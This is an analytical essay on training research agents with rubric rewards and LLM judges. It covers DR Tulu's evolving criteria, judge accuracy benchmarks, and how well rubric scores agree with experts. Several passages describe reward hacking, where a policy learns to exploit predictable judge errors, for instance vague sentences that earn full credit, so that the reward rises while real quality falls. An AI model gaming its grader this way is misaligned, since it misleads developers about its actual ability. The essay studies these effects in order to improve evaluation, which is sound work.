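For yes/no verdicts, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of reports that the criterion applies to. It is highest when the group splits evenly. It measures how well a criterion separates the reports in one group, not how much the criterion matters. An invented quotation is much worse than a missing summary, but the program deletes the criterion against invented quotations because only one report contains one.

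It can also favour bad criteria. If a criterion is so vague that the judge's verdicts are close to coin flips, their standard deviation will usually be near the maximum of 0.5, and the program will favour that criterion over a clear one that most reports meet.

The program deletes a negative criterion that works, because its scores have a standard deviation of zero once none of the eight reports contains the fault. If the fault returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again. The damage is limited because the program never deletes the initial criteria.

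### The training run

Shao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 16,000 worked examples, most of them from GPT-5. This supervised stage took 136 GPU hours, compared with 27,000 for reinforcement learning on the 9,000 questions.

| | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
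| After supervised training | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

Two of these figures don't match the more detailed ones in the paper. The four scores after supervised training average 54.5, not 53.9, which makes the gain from reinforcement learning 11.1 points instead of 11.7. The components of OpenAI's ScholarQA score average 76.9, not 79.6.

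DR Tulu's small lead over OpenAI's product comes entirely from ScholarQA, a set of questions about scientific literature. OpenAI's product is ahead on the other three benchmarks, although two of its scores there come from samples of only 100 questions. Half of the ScholarQA score depends on citations, where the two systems differ most. DR Tulu scored 90.5 for citation precision and 71.6 for recall, against 77.4 and 43.1 for OpenAI's product. Their scores on the benchmark's rubric were almost level, at 92.4 and 91.5. DR Tulu cites the exact extract it used, while OpenAI's product gives only a link to the page, so an evaluator has to find the supporting passage.

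Longer training helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. After 1,000 steps, the agent had gained 13.5 of its eventual 16 points on ScholarQA, but only 1.1 of 6.4 on DeepResearchBench and 4.1 of 14.7 on HealthBench. A developer who stopped there would have concluded that the method mainly improves literature reviews and citations.

### What the changing rubric contributed

Shao and colleagues compared different kinds of fixed rubric by training an earlier version of the supervised model for 500 steps on scientific questions only.

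| Fixed rubric | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Written from memory (closed-book) | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Written from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Training with rubrics written from search results gave the best average score, but a slightly lower score than closed-book rubrics on ScholarQA, the benchmark most like the training questions. The average was higher because scores fell less on other benchmarks. Besides ScholarQA, only HealthBench improved, by 0.4 points. Each rubric was tested in a single run of 500 steps, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

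A longer experiment compared a run that used both the evolving criteria and the initial search-based ones with a run that used only the initial ones. Over 2,500 steps, the evolving criteria added up to 2 points to the average of three benchmarks, and the gap widened as training went on. This fits the idea that a fixed rubric becomes less useful over time. But the gap was small compared with the total gain from reinforcement learning, most of which probably came from the initial criteria and the length of the run.

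The evolving criteria also cost money, because GPT-4.1 had to read 128,000 groups of eight rollouts over the main run. Each group contains at most about 131,000 tokens, so reading them all would cost at most $34,000 at an assumed $2 per million input tokens. This excludes the cost of judging the reports on the extra criteria.

A cheaper model can do much of this work. In one run, Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, judged the reports and wrote the evolving criteria. After 1,000 steps, the agent trained this way averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the agent trained with the GPT models. Shao and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't depend on a stronger model. This is true of the judging, but both agents had first learned from GPT-5's rollouts. The initial criteria probably also came from a GPT model, because the description of the experiment mentions replacing only the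 judge and the writer of the evolving criteria. With Qwen3-8B, most of the improvement was again on ScholarQA, and the DeepResearchBench score rose by only 0.1.

### Why a higher reward can mean a worse agent

The training reward was a poor guide for choosing between runs. When Shao and colleagues started from plain Qwen3-8B instead of the supervised model, the run got a higher reward but much lower benchmark scores, and it made far more tool calls. Within a single run, benchmark scores usually rose with the reward.

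Shao and colleagues suggest several explanations, which they did not test separately. The benchmarks' rubrics may include criteria that the training rubrics rarely cover. The policy may also have learned to write reports that GPT-4.1-mini scores highly, while the benchmarks use other judges. A weaker starting model could make this worse, because if all eight reports are poor, the judge may choose between them based on superficial features.

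Evolving rubrics also make rewards hard to compare. Two runs produce different reports, so GPT-4.1 writes different criteria for them, and their total rewards don't measure the same thing. Even within a run, the reward can fall because the new criteria are harder. Only the initial criteria stay the same, so only the scores on those criteria can be compared across runs and over the course of training.

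Technical problems also affected the reward. The project's search credits ran out several times, and one tool returned only errors until someone topped up the account. The reward dropped each time, yet most benchmark scores kept improving over the run. The reward also jumped after a restart around step 2,000. A developer who watched only the reward curve could have misread these events, so outside tests are a better basis for choosing which version of an agent to keep.

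### A test on genetic variants

One of Shao and colleagues' outside tests has 47 questions about 24 genetic variants that cause disease. For example, a question might ask whether a variant stops a protein from working or makes it overactive. The answers help determine whether a patient might be eligible for a treatment that targets the faulty gene. Medical experts had already agreed on the answers while developing guidelines for this kind of treatment.

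GPT-4.1 graded the reports on whether they contained the experts' facts, whether the cited sources supported the claims, whether the evidence was of the kind requested, and whether the report related different sources to each other. DR Tulu scored higher on all four measures than Qwen3-8B with the same search tools. It was competitive with the systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the three measures of evidence, but both systems scored higher on including the experts' facts, the measure closest to what a doctor needs. This suggests that the small agent learned to document its answers better than it learned to get them right.

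One of its reports concerns a variant in a gene linked to a rare form of migraine. The report concludes that the variant probably makes a calcium channel overactive, and sensibly acknowledges that it found no laboratory measurements of this variant. But for the claim that such variants need laboratory study, it cites an unlikely source, a page whose title describes a list of 90 disease-causing variants.

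### Criteria from pairs of answers

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) also adds criteria during training, but its policy doesn't search. At each step, the current policy and a control policy each answer a question eight times. The control is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. The language model o3-mini compares the answers in eight pairs and writes new criteria for differences that the rubric misses. It must base each criterion on the answers rather than its own knowledge. A further prompt merges duplicates, leaving about eight criteria, which are added to a rubric written by people. The next step starts again from the human-written rubric.

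Rezaei and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, one on 1,500 everyday questions and the other on 1,864 science and mathematics questions. In the table, the GPQA scores come from the science and mathematics version, and the other scores come from the everyday version.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
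| Human rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubric and fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human rubric and criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Human rubric and pairs, with the initial model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Human rubric and pairs, with the previous step as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The largest gain is 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but it falls to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of it may reflect longer answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the gain is only three or four of 198 questions. The results still favour the method fairly consistently. On held-out questions with human-written rubrics, scores rose by about 2 points in both versions.

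It is less certain that comparing pairs was the reason. The single-answer criteria came only from the initial model's answers, so o3-mini had no answers from the current policy to work from. Using the previous step's policy as the control also worked about as well as using the initial model, even though two policies one step apart are almost identical. The useful contrast may therefore be between two different answers, which DR Tulu's method also gets from a group of rollouts.

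Rezaei and colleagues give a theoretical argument for adding criteria. Suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and that the rubric includes only some of them. Under a simplified version of GRPO, they show that

size of the error in the update ≤ G × total weight of the missing criteria

where G is a measure of how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. The argument assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that each new criterion really is part of true quality, with the right weight. A wrong criterion introduces an error of its own.

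A step in the proof gives a tighter limit, which uses the standard deviation of the missing part of the reward instead of its total weight. The effect of leaving out one criterion is then proportional to the size of its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. DR Tulu's pruning ranks criteria by standard deviation alone, which makes sense if they all matter equally but ignores any differences in weight. In the earlier example, multiplying by weight would give 1.32 for the invented quotation (weight −4) and 0.50 for the opening summary (weight 1), so the program would keep the more important criterion.

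The added criteria can distort a rubric. One of the science questions asks for an economical way to make a chemical from glyoxal and for the hazards involved. The human rubric has positive weights totalling 51. The method added 13 criteria with a total weight of 43. Several of them repeat existing requirements, such as starting from glyoxal, identifying hazards and naming chemicals correctly. Others ask for advice on large-scale production, which the user didn't request.

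A rubric written by comparing answers without outside evidence can also reward errors. To show what a fixed rubric misses, Rezaei and colleagues use a question about testing for carbon dioxide. Two answers correctly say that the gas turns limewater milky, and both get full marks. One wrongly adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, when sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The researchers treat this addition as a strength, but a criterion based on it would train the policy to make a false claim. DR Tulu's search results could help the rubric writer catch such mistakes, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same questions.

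### New questions as well as new criteria

Another way to keep up with the policy is to replace the questions as well as the rubrics. *ARISE-RL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to write questions with rubrics and a solver to answer them. The generator must call a search tool before it writes its criteria, which is meant to keep it from inventing requirements. This ensures that the generator has seen the tool's output, but not that the criteria agree with it.

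The solver attempts each new question eight times. If c of the attempts succeed, the generator's reward is

1 + 2 × (1 − |c − 4| ÷ 4)

The reward is highest, at 3, when four attempts succeed, and falls to 1 when all or none succeed. It is zero if the generator skipped the tool call or produced a badly formatted task. The aim is to find questions at the edge of the solver's ability, where GRPO has the most differences between attempts to learn from.

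The solver earns 0.8 times the share of criteria it meets, plus 0.2 for meeting all of them. An attempt succeeds if it scores at least 0.9, which requires meeting every criterion. One unreliable criterion can therefore make an easy question look difficult. If the judge scores that criterion at random and the solver always meets the others, the generator earns about 2.5 on average. As with DR Tulu's pruning, a measure meant to find informative criteria can't distinguish them from ambiguous ones.

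Zhang and colleagues also use hints, which a language model writes after reviewing the solver's attempts. The solver then tries again with the hints. If the average reward rises by more than 0.05, training moves the solver's behaviour without the hints towards its behaviour with them. The generator learns from hints in the same way. On a travel-planning benchmark, the hints met this threshold 72% of the time.

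The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on two deep research benchmarks, ResearchRubrics and a 100-question benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built. Scores are percentages of the rubric.

| Version | ResearchRubrics | Their own benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.7 | 73.5 |
| Full method | 47.9 | 78.1 |
| Without the reward for difficulty | 45.6 | 74.3 |
| Without the tool requirement | 44.7 | 72.0 |
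| Without learning from hints | 42.2 | 71.6 |

The full method improves both scores, which rose in each of its three rounds of training. Without the hints, training on the generated questions and rubrics left the agent worse at research than before, though it still improved at travel planning and everyday tasks with several tools.

Even the gains on research are hard to interpret, because GPT-5.2 judged the reports in both training and testing. Before this training, the 9-billion-parameter model already scored higher than GPT-5.2 on both research benchmarks, 44.7 to 43.4 and 73.5 to 71.3. Either the small model was already better at research than a much more capable one, or these scores reflect something other than research ability.

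## How accurately a model judges a single criterion

Every rubric reward depends on a judge that can tell whether a report meets a criterion. On clear criteria written by people, the best judge in a 2026 test was right about 95% of the time, as often as trained human annotators. Most of the other judges were right about 90% of the time. How much the remaining errors matter depends largely on whether an agent can learn to cause them.

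### What the judge reads

The most detailed evidence comes from RuVerBench, the benchmark of model judges for which Peng and colleagues collected human verdicts. For a research report, the judge receives the question, the final report and one criterion, and answers "yes" or "no" with a short reason. The prompt instructs it to answer "yes" if the report clearly expresses the main content of the criterion, in whatever words, and "no" if the report covers the criterion only partly or not at all, and to pay special attention to numbers and technical details.

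Suppose a criterion requires a report on corporate social responsibility to name investors and regulators as the main audience of narrow reporting. A report that names "shareholders and supervisory authorities" should pass, but one that names only investors should fail.

In RuVerBench, the judge doesn't receive the report's sources, so it can check whether the report gives a certain figure but not whether the cited page supports it. The benchmark therefore tests how well a judge reads a report, not how well it checks facts. Some training methods also give the judge evidence, as *DEEPRUBRIC* does for factual criteria.

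A judge can also read the whole rollout, as in the coding-agent part of RuVerBench. The best judge scored 89.4% there, compared with 94.7% on research reports. The gap may be partly due to length, since the rollouts were about seven times as long as the reports, but coding also differs from research in many other ways. Giving a judge all of a research agent's searches could likewise make some of its verdicts less accurate.

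### Accuracy on research reports

RuVerBench has 2,458 criteria, and 1,615 of them concern research reports. Human annotators marked 631 of these as met and 984 as not met, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right 61% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria. Always answering "no" would score 50%, the same as guessing. The overall score is the average across four categories. The table shows seven of the 18 judges.

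| Judge | Format | Numbers | Facts | Logic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 94.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 90.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 91.0 | 86.4 | 91.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.9 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7 | 90.6 | 86.3 | 83.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 53.4 | 51.6 |

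The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5%, level with the best judge. This comparison slightly favours the humans, because the labels used for scoring come from their verdicts. If both groups made the same mistake, it became the label, and a judge that avoided it was marked wrong.

The judges other than Llama averaged 93.8% on format, 90.4% on numbers, 88.8% on facts and 87.8% on logic. A format criterion may only require the judge to find a table, while a logic criterion may require it to check whether the report connects a cause to an effect, and the relevant passages can be pages apart. Gemini, however, did as well on logic as on format.

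Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B are about the same size, but Llama's verdicts were barely better than guesses. Llama is an older model and was the only judge that didn't reason before answering. Many of the others reasoned at their highest available setting. Developers often train agents with cheaper judges, and the test did not include GPT-4.1-mini, which Shao and colleagues used as their training judge. The verdicts in a typical training run may therefore be less accurate than most of those in the table.

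The criteria were also unusually clear-cut. Before labelling, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on taste, combined several independent conditions or relied on missing information, dropping about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable. If those had been kept and Gemini had judged them no better than chance, its score would have been about 92%. That estimate applies to rubrics that people wrote and checked. Rubrics that a model writes for training, without human review, probably contain more ambiguous or unverifiable criteria.

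### Prompts, batches and votes

Peng and colleagues tested several ways of using a judge on a fifth of the benchmark, which includes about 320 criteria for research reports. The table shows the lowest and highest changes in balanced accuracy among six judges on those criteria. The baseline is the ordinary prompt with one criterion per call or, for the votes, a single vote.

| Change | Lowest | Highest |
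|---|---|---|
| Prompt that stresses accepting equivalent wording | −2.5 | +2.4 |
| Prompt that demands explicit and complete coverage | −4.0 | +1.0 |
| Two criteria per call | −3.7 | +1.8 |
| Three criteria per call | −6.5 | +2.3 |
| Four criteria per call | −1.9 | +0.8 |
| Majority of three votes | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Majority of five votes | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| Majority of nine votes | +0.3 | +0.9 |

On 320 criteria, a two-point change is about six verdicts, so many of these differences could be noise. Five of the six judges did worse with three criteria per call than with four, which batch size alone can't easily explain.

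The strict prompt lowered the scores of four judges. On coding agents, the same kind of prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt that helps one judge can hurt another. Batching was also much riskier for coding. Every judge lost accuracy when given four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points.

Majority voting helps only on criteria that the judge usually gets right. If each verdict has an 80% chance of being correct, a majority of three is correct 90% of the time, but if the chance is only 30%, the majority is correct 22% of the time. Peng and colleagues saw both effects when GPT-OSS-120B judged coding agents. On about a fifth of the criteria, the judge was wrong more often than right. A single vote on those criteria was correct 10.5% of the time, and a majority of nine was never correct. Across all criteria, using nine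 votes lowered the judge's score by 3.6 points.

Voting improved the research scores by at most about a point, although these judges had error rates of around 10%. Most of their errors must therefore recur when the same judge grades the same report again.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made mostly different errors when judging research reports, with an average overlap of 16%. One vote from each would probably correct more errors than three votes from any one of them, but Peng and colleagues didn't test such a panel.

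### Keeping only the criteria on which judges agree

In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro to select criteria for financial reports. They took 104 questions from users of a financial research service and collected a report on each question from each of ten commercial products. Language models read the reports and wrote 14,450 yes/no criteria, about 139 per question.

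To check the panel, three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each judged a sample of 4,052 pairs, each a report and a criterion. A judge agreed with an analyst 84.8% of the time on average, and two analysts agreed with each other 81.1% of the time. If every criterion had one right answer and all errors were independent, these figures would imply an accuracy of about 94% for a judge and 89% for an analyst.

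Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy. Two analysts can have different but defensible views on whether a report explains a risk well enough, and three model judges may agree because their training was similar. Still, replacing one of the analysts with one of the judges would not have lowered the average agreement.

The judges received all the criteria for a report in a single prompt. Luan and colleagues ran the same prompt three times, and 91% of the verdicts stayed the same. Verdicts changed most often on criteria about insight (10.0%) and least often on those about following instructions (6.9%). This test measures consistency, not accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake three times.

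Luan and colleagues then kept a criterion only if all three judges agreed on all ten reports, which left 3,687 of the 14,450 criteria. They also removed 1,087 criteria on which every report got the same verdict, nearly always a pass, leaving 2,600.

The rule removes most criteria with an ordinary amount of disagreement, including some that experts find clear, so the low pass rate does not mean that three quarters of the criteria were bad. In the sample that the analysts checked, the judges were unanimous on 85% of the pairs. A criterion with an 85% chance of a unanimous verdict on each report has only about a 19% chance of unanimity on all ten. The analysts were unanimous on 245 of the 616 pairs on which the judges split.

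The rule probably removes criteria about insight most often, because their verdicts were the least stable, although Luan and colleagues don't report how many criteria of each kind it kept. It also tends to remove criteria that make fine distinctions, because one borderline report is enough to remove a criterion.

Unanimous judges can still be wrong. On 38 pairs, all three judges gave one verdict and all three analysts gave the other. On another 569, the judges were unanimous but the analysts weren't. Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not proven correct. A rubric made only of these criteria would give more consistent verdicts as a training reward, but the agent would learn nothing from criteria that judges find difficult.

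### Independent labels and approved verdicts

The way people check a judge affects how accurate it appears. In RuVerBench, the two groups of annotators could not see each other's labels or any judge's verdict. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead showed human reviewers the judge's analysis and score for each criterion. This check covered ten reports with 254 criteria and supported the evaluation of the paper's research agent.

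Reviewing a judge's verdicts is quicker than labelling from scratch, but it makes some errors easy to miss. If the judge wrongly says that a report lacks something, the reviewer has to search the whole report to find the mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts a near match, its reason points the reviewer to a passage that looks right. Even an approval rate close to 100% would therefore be weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than high agreement with independent labels.

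A judge's reasons are more useful after people have recorded their own verdicts. In ProfBench, the judge correctly rejected an answer about a chemical mechanism after an expert had accepted it. A developer can have experts label a sample independently, then ask them to review the judge's reasons only where they disagree with its verdict. This finds errors made by either the expert or the judge, but not errors they share.

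### Which errors judges make

Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can make very different errors. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, used 210 short science answers to measure whether judges tend to wrongly accept or wrongly reject. Each answer contains a random selection of the ten statements on a checklist. A missing statement is often replaced by a similar sentence with different content. Because the statements in each answer are known, the correct verdicts are certain without human labelling.

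Claude Haiku 4.5 judged these answers, and 180 of its responses had a usable format. It accepted 10.4% of the statements that were missing from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 94.7%, the same as Gemini's on research reports, but almost all of its errors favoured the answer. For example, one answer explains how a refrigerator works without mentioning an expansion valve, but the judge accepted the statement that the refrigerant passes through one.

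Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, and 96 items had none. Zhu notes that the task was probably easier than applying a realistic rubric, because the statements appeared word for word in the answers.

*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic work and found judging errors concentrated in certain models and kinds of run. It ran 42 models as agents on general tasks such as data analysis, coding and visual search. Simple rules flagged suspicious scores, and a second judge from another model family checked them against the record of the run. The second judge rejected 143 positive scores, including some for empty outputs or missing files. Of these, 86 came from runs in which the agent was stuck in a loop, and 124 came from 12 small models running on local hardware. The audit covered only positive scores, so it can't show whether the original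 judge was too generous overall.

Passing work that should fail can be a serious problem with small judges. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to judge customer-service agents. It passed 17.3% of failed runs with a generic prompt and 11.5% with a rubric developed from labelled runs. The difference was only three runs, and the model judged whole runs rather than single criteria.

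Peng and colleagues examined judges' errors on research reports and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 often accepted partial reasoning or near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be too strict. One criterion required all the information in a report to come from 2019 to 2023. Gemini judged this criterion met because the report gave those years as its period, although some of the evidence was older. In another case, an answer described a filter that detects matches with public code. Claude rejected the answer because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

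A wrong "yes" from the judge gives the report points it hasn't earned if the criterion has a positive weight, but takes points away for a fault the report doesn't have if the weight is negative.

### How errors shrink the reward

Let a be the share of unmet criteria that a judge accepts, and b the share of met criteria that it rejects. A report that doesn't meet a criterion gets a "yes" with probability a, and a report that does meet it gets a "yes" with probability 1 − b. Meeting the criterion therefore raises the expected verdict by

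(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A perfect judge has a gain of 1. The gain equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, because balanced accuracy is 1 − (a + b)/2. It is 0.89 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.83 for GPT-5.4, 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. A judge with 90% balanced accuracy therefore gives 20% less reward for improving a report than a perfect judge would.

If all the weights in a rubric are positive and the same error rates apply to every criterion, then

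expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

The earlier rubric on corporate social responsibility has three positive criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. Report A meets the criteria worth 5 and 2, so its true reward is 0.70. Report D meets only the one worth 5, so its true reward is 0.50. If a and b are both 0.1 for the judge, the expected rewards are 0.66 for A and 0.50 for D, and A's lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16.

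This shrinkage alone would do little harm, because GRPO cancels any shift or change of scale that affects every report equally. But the judge's verdicts also vary at random around these averages. If its errors are independent, each report's reward has a standard deviation of about 0.18, which is larger than the expected gap between A and D. The better report, A, scores higher 71% of the time, the two tie 13%, and D scores higher 16%.

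Adding criteria reduces the noise in the total reward but also makes each criterion count for less. With 25 equally weighted criteria and the same judge, the standard deviation of the reward falls to 0.06, but meeting one more criterion raises the expected reward by only 0.032.

GRPO also doesn't cancel differences in accuracy between criteria. GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy is 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic, so meeting a format criterion raises the average reward by 90% of its weight, while meeting a logic criterion raises it by 73%. This unintentionally lowers the effective weight of logic by about a fifth relative to format.

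### Random errors and predictable errors

As long as a + b is less than 1, random errors don't change the direction of learning, but the policy needs more rollouts to learn the same thing. Report D sometimes beats report A, but A wins more often. Over many rollouts, training still favours reports that explain how the approaches differ in scope, which is the criterion that separates A from D.

Predictable errors can change the direction of learning. Suppose two judges each accept every report that meets the criterion on scope and 10% of the reports that don't. One judge makes these errors at random. The other accepts a failing report only if it contains a vague sentence about scope, as one in ten of them does. Both judges would have the same balanced accuracy, 95%, in a test on these reports.

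The criterion is worth 2 points out of 10, or 0.20 of the reward. The expected reward from this criterion alone is:

| What the report contains about scope | Judge with random errors | Judge with predictable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0 |
| A vague sentence | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| A proper explanation | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the judge predictably accepts a vague sentence in place of a proper explanation, the sentence earns the same reward and is easier to write. It would earn nothing extra if the judge's errors were random. If training makes the sentence more common, the share of failing reports that the judge accepts, a, goes up. Once all failing reports contain the sentence, a has risen from 0.1 to 1, and meeting the criterion earns no extra reward. The judge's balanced accuracy has then fallen from 95% to 50%, although the judge hasn't changed.

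A judge can make the same error repeatedly without giving the agent anything to exploit. If it marks a criterion as met whatever the report contains, every rollout gets the same points for that criterion. Those points don't affect the GRPO update, so the agent never learns to meet the criterion. The greater risk comes from errors that depend on something the agent can change, such as accepting a partial answer or a near match. Peng and colleagues found such errors in some of the most accurate judges they tested.

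## Whether rubric scores agree with experts about whole reports

A judge could grade every criterion correctly and still produce a total that experts reject, because the total also depends on which criteria the rubric contains, how it weights them and how the formula combines them. Researchers test all of this at once by comparing rubric scores with experts' ratings or rankings of whole reports. In the tests below, rubric scores mostly ranked clearly better reports higher, but they were much less reliable when the reports were similar, as rollouts of one policy usually are.

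### How correct verdicts can give a wrong total

A rubric may leave out something that matters. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scored reports from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions. Five concern the report itself, including its analysis, structure and style. On these, GPT-5.2 without web search averaged 6.99, and OpenAI's deep research product averaged 6.33. The other two cover whether sources support the claims and whether the report uses enough sources. Across all seven, GPT-5.2 averaged 5.89 and the deep research product averaged 6.50. A rubric with no criteria about sources would therefore give a higher score to the model that did not search the web, even if every verdict were right.

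The weights may also be wrong. In the earlier example about corporate social responsibility, report B scores 0.60 even though it attributes a claim to a source that doesn't contain it. Report D, which only identifies the main audience, scores 0.50. An expert who no longer trusts B's citations might prefer D. If the fault had a weight of −6 instead of −4, B would score 0.40 and rank below D, as it would for that expert.

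A weighted sum can overrate a report when the value of one quality depends on another. For example, if a report describes one of two reporting standards wrongly, its comparison of them is worth little, but the report still gets the points for comparing them.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of reports that the score and the expert put in the same order. Rank correlation puts the same kind of comparison on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). There are two common versions:

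Kendall's τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of reports, and d is the difference between a report's two ranks. These formulas assume no ties. The rubric in the example ranks the four reports A, B, D, C. If the expert ranks them A, D, B, C, they agree on five of the six pairs. Pairwise agreement is 83%, τ is 0.67 and ρ is 0.80, so the same result can look better or worse depending on the measure.

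An agreement figure also depends on what the researchers counted. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025), experts ranked three reports on each of 120 questions, and the judge's rankings had an "exact match accuracy" of 61.11%. This figure suggests that the researchers counted single reports or pairs rather than whole rankings, because it matches 220 out of 360 but no whole number out of 120. Guessing would get a third of single reports or half of pairs right, compared with only 17% of whole rankings. The judge had no task-specific rubric, and the researchers had already tuned its prompts on the same questions.

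Agreement also depends on how much the reports differ in quality. Suppose a rubric score equals a report's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the reports come from very different systems, true quality might have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation between score and quality is 20 ÷ √(20² + 10²) = 0.89. If the reports are rollouts of one policy, true quality might have a standard deviation of only 5 points, and the correlation drops to 0.45 even though the scoring error is the same size.

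Different systems can also be easier to rank than two rollouts of one policy because a strong system tends to be better at most things, so almost any sensible list of criteria will put it first. Two rollouts share the policy's general strengths and may differ mainly in whether one important claim is right.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five annotators, four of them computer scientists, rank reports from six systems on computer science questions. They compared these rankings with scores from ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that combines a content rubric with measures of relevance and citation quality. Kendall's τ was 0.40 for the systems' average scores and 0.25 for single reports. Without ties, a τ of 0.25 would mean that the rankings and scores agreed on the order of about 62% of pairs of reports. The 0.40 is a rough estimate because it is based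 on only six systems.

Averaging helps because random errors cancel, as they do over many rollouts in training, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference that experts don't share, such as one for reports that mention more things.

### The same verdicts, added up differently

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that simply adding up criterion scores can lose information. Its rubrics come from trees of linked Wikipedia articles. Each tree has ten main branches, and each link is a criterion for whether the report covers the relationship between two topics. A question has about 306 criteria on average.

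The benchmark computes two scores from the verdicts. Breadth gives each main branch equal weight, and a report gets some credit for a branch even if it covers only the branch's more detailed points. Depth measures how far the report follows a chain of related points, and gives less credit for a detail if the report skips the point that connects it to the topic. The overall score is √(breadth × depth), so a report with breadth 0.8 and depth 0.2 gets 0.40, rather than the 0.50 a plain average would give.

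Three experts rated 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. The reports came from six agents answering the same 12 questions. Huang and colleagues then combined the same set of verdicts into scores in several ways and calculated how well each way's scores correlated with the experts' overall ratings within each question.

| How the score combines the verdicts | Spearman's ρ |
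|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 0.60 |
| Share of criteria met, balanced across levels of the tree | 0.72 |
| Breadth and depth | 0.83 |

The verdicts are identical in every row, so better judging can't explain the difference. The breadth and depth scores also correlated at 0.78 and 0.81 with the experts' separate ratings of those qualities. But rating breadth and depth may have led the experts to think about overall quality in the benchmark's terms. There were also only 12 questions, and the six agents probably differed more than rollouts of one policy would.

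Most training rewards are weighted sums, so they resemble the first row, although a short rubric with carefully chosen weights should do better than 306 equally weighted criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* already builds its rubrics from evidence trees and could use a similar rule, but its rubrics have only about seven criteria per question, which leaves little structure for the rule to use.

Huang and colleagues count a partly met criterion as not met. They chose this binary scoring because their judges agreed with people on individual criteria more often with two verdicts than with a third for "partly met". Macro F1 fell from 0.89 with two verdicts to 0.81 with three for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.87 to 0.63 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. As with the similar result from ResearchRubrics, some of the drop comes from adding an option. The test also doesn't show which scale ranks whole reports better. Partial credit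 could make a report's total score more accurate even if the individual verdicts are less consistent.

### What guidance from experts adds

Han and colleagues tested whether more detailed criteria make a judge agree more with experts. Their rubric has 101 items, drawn from 80 professional and academic standards, that apply to every report. For each task, an expert in the field also wrote guidance listing specific points that an adequate report should cover. This guidance resembles the rubrics used in training more than the 101 general items do.

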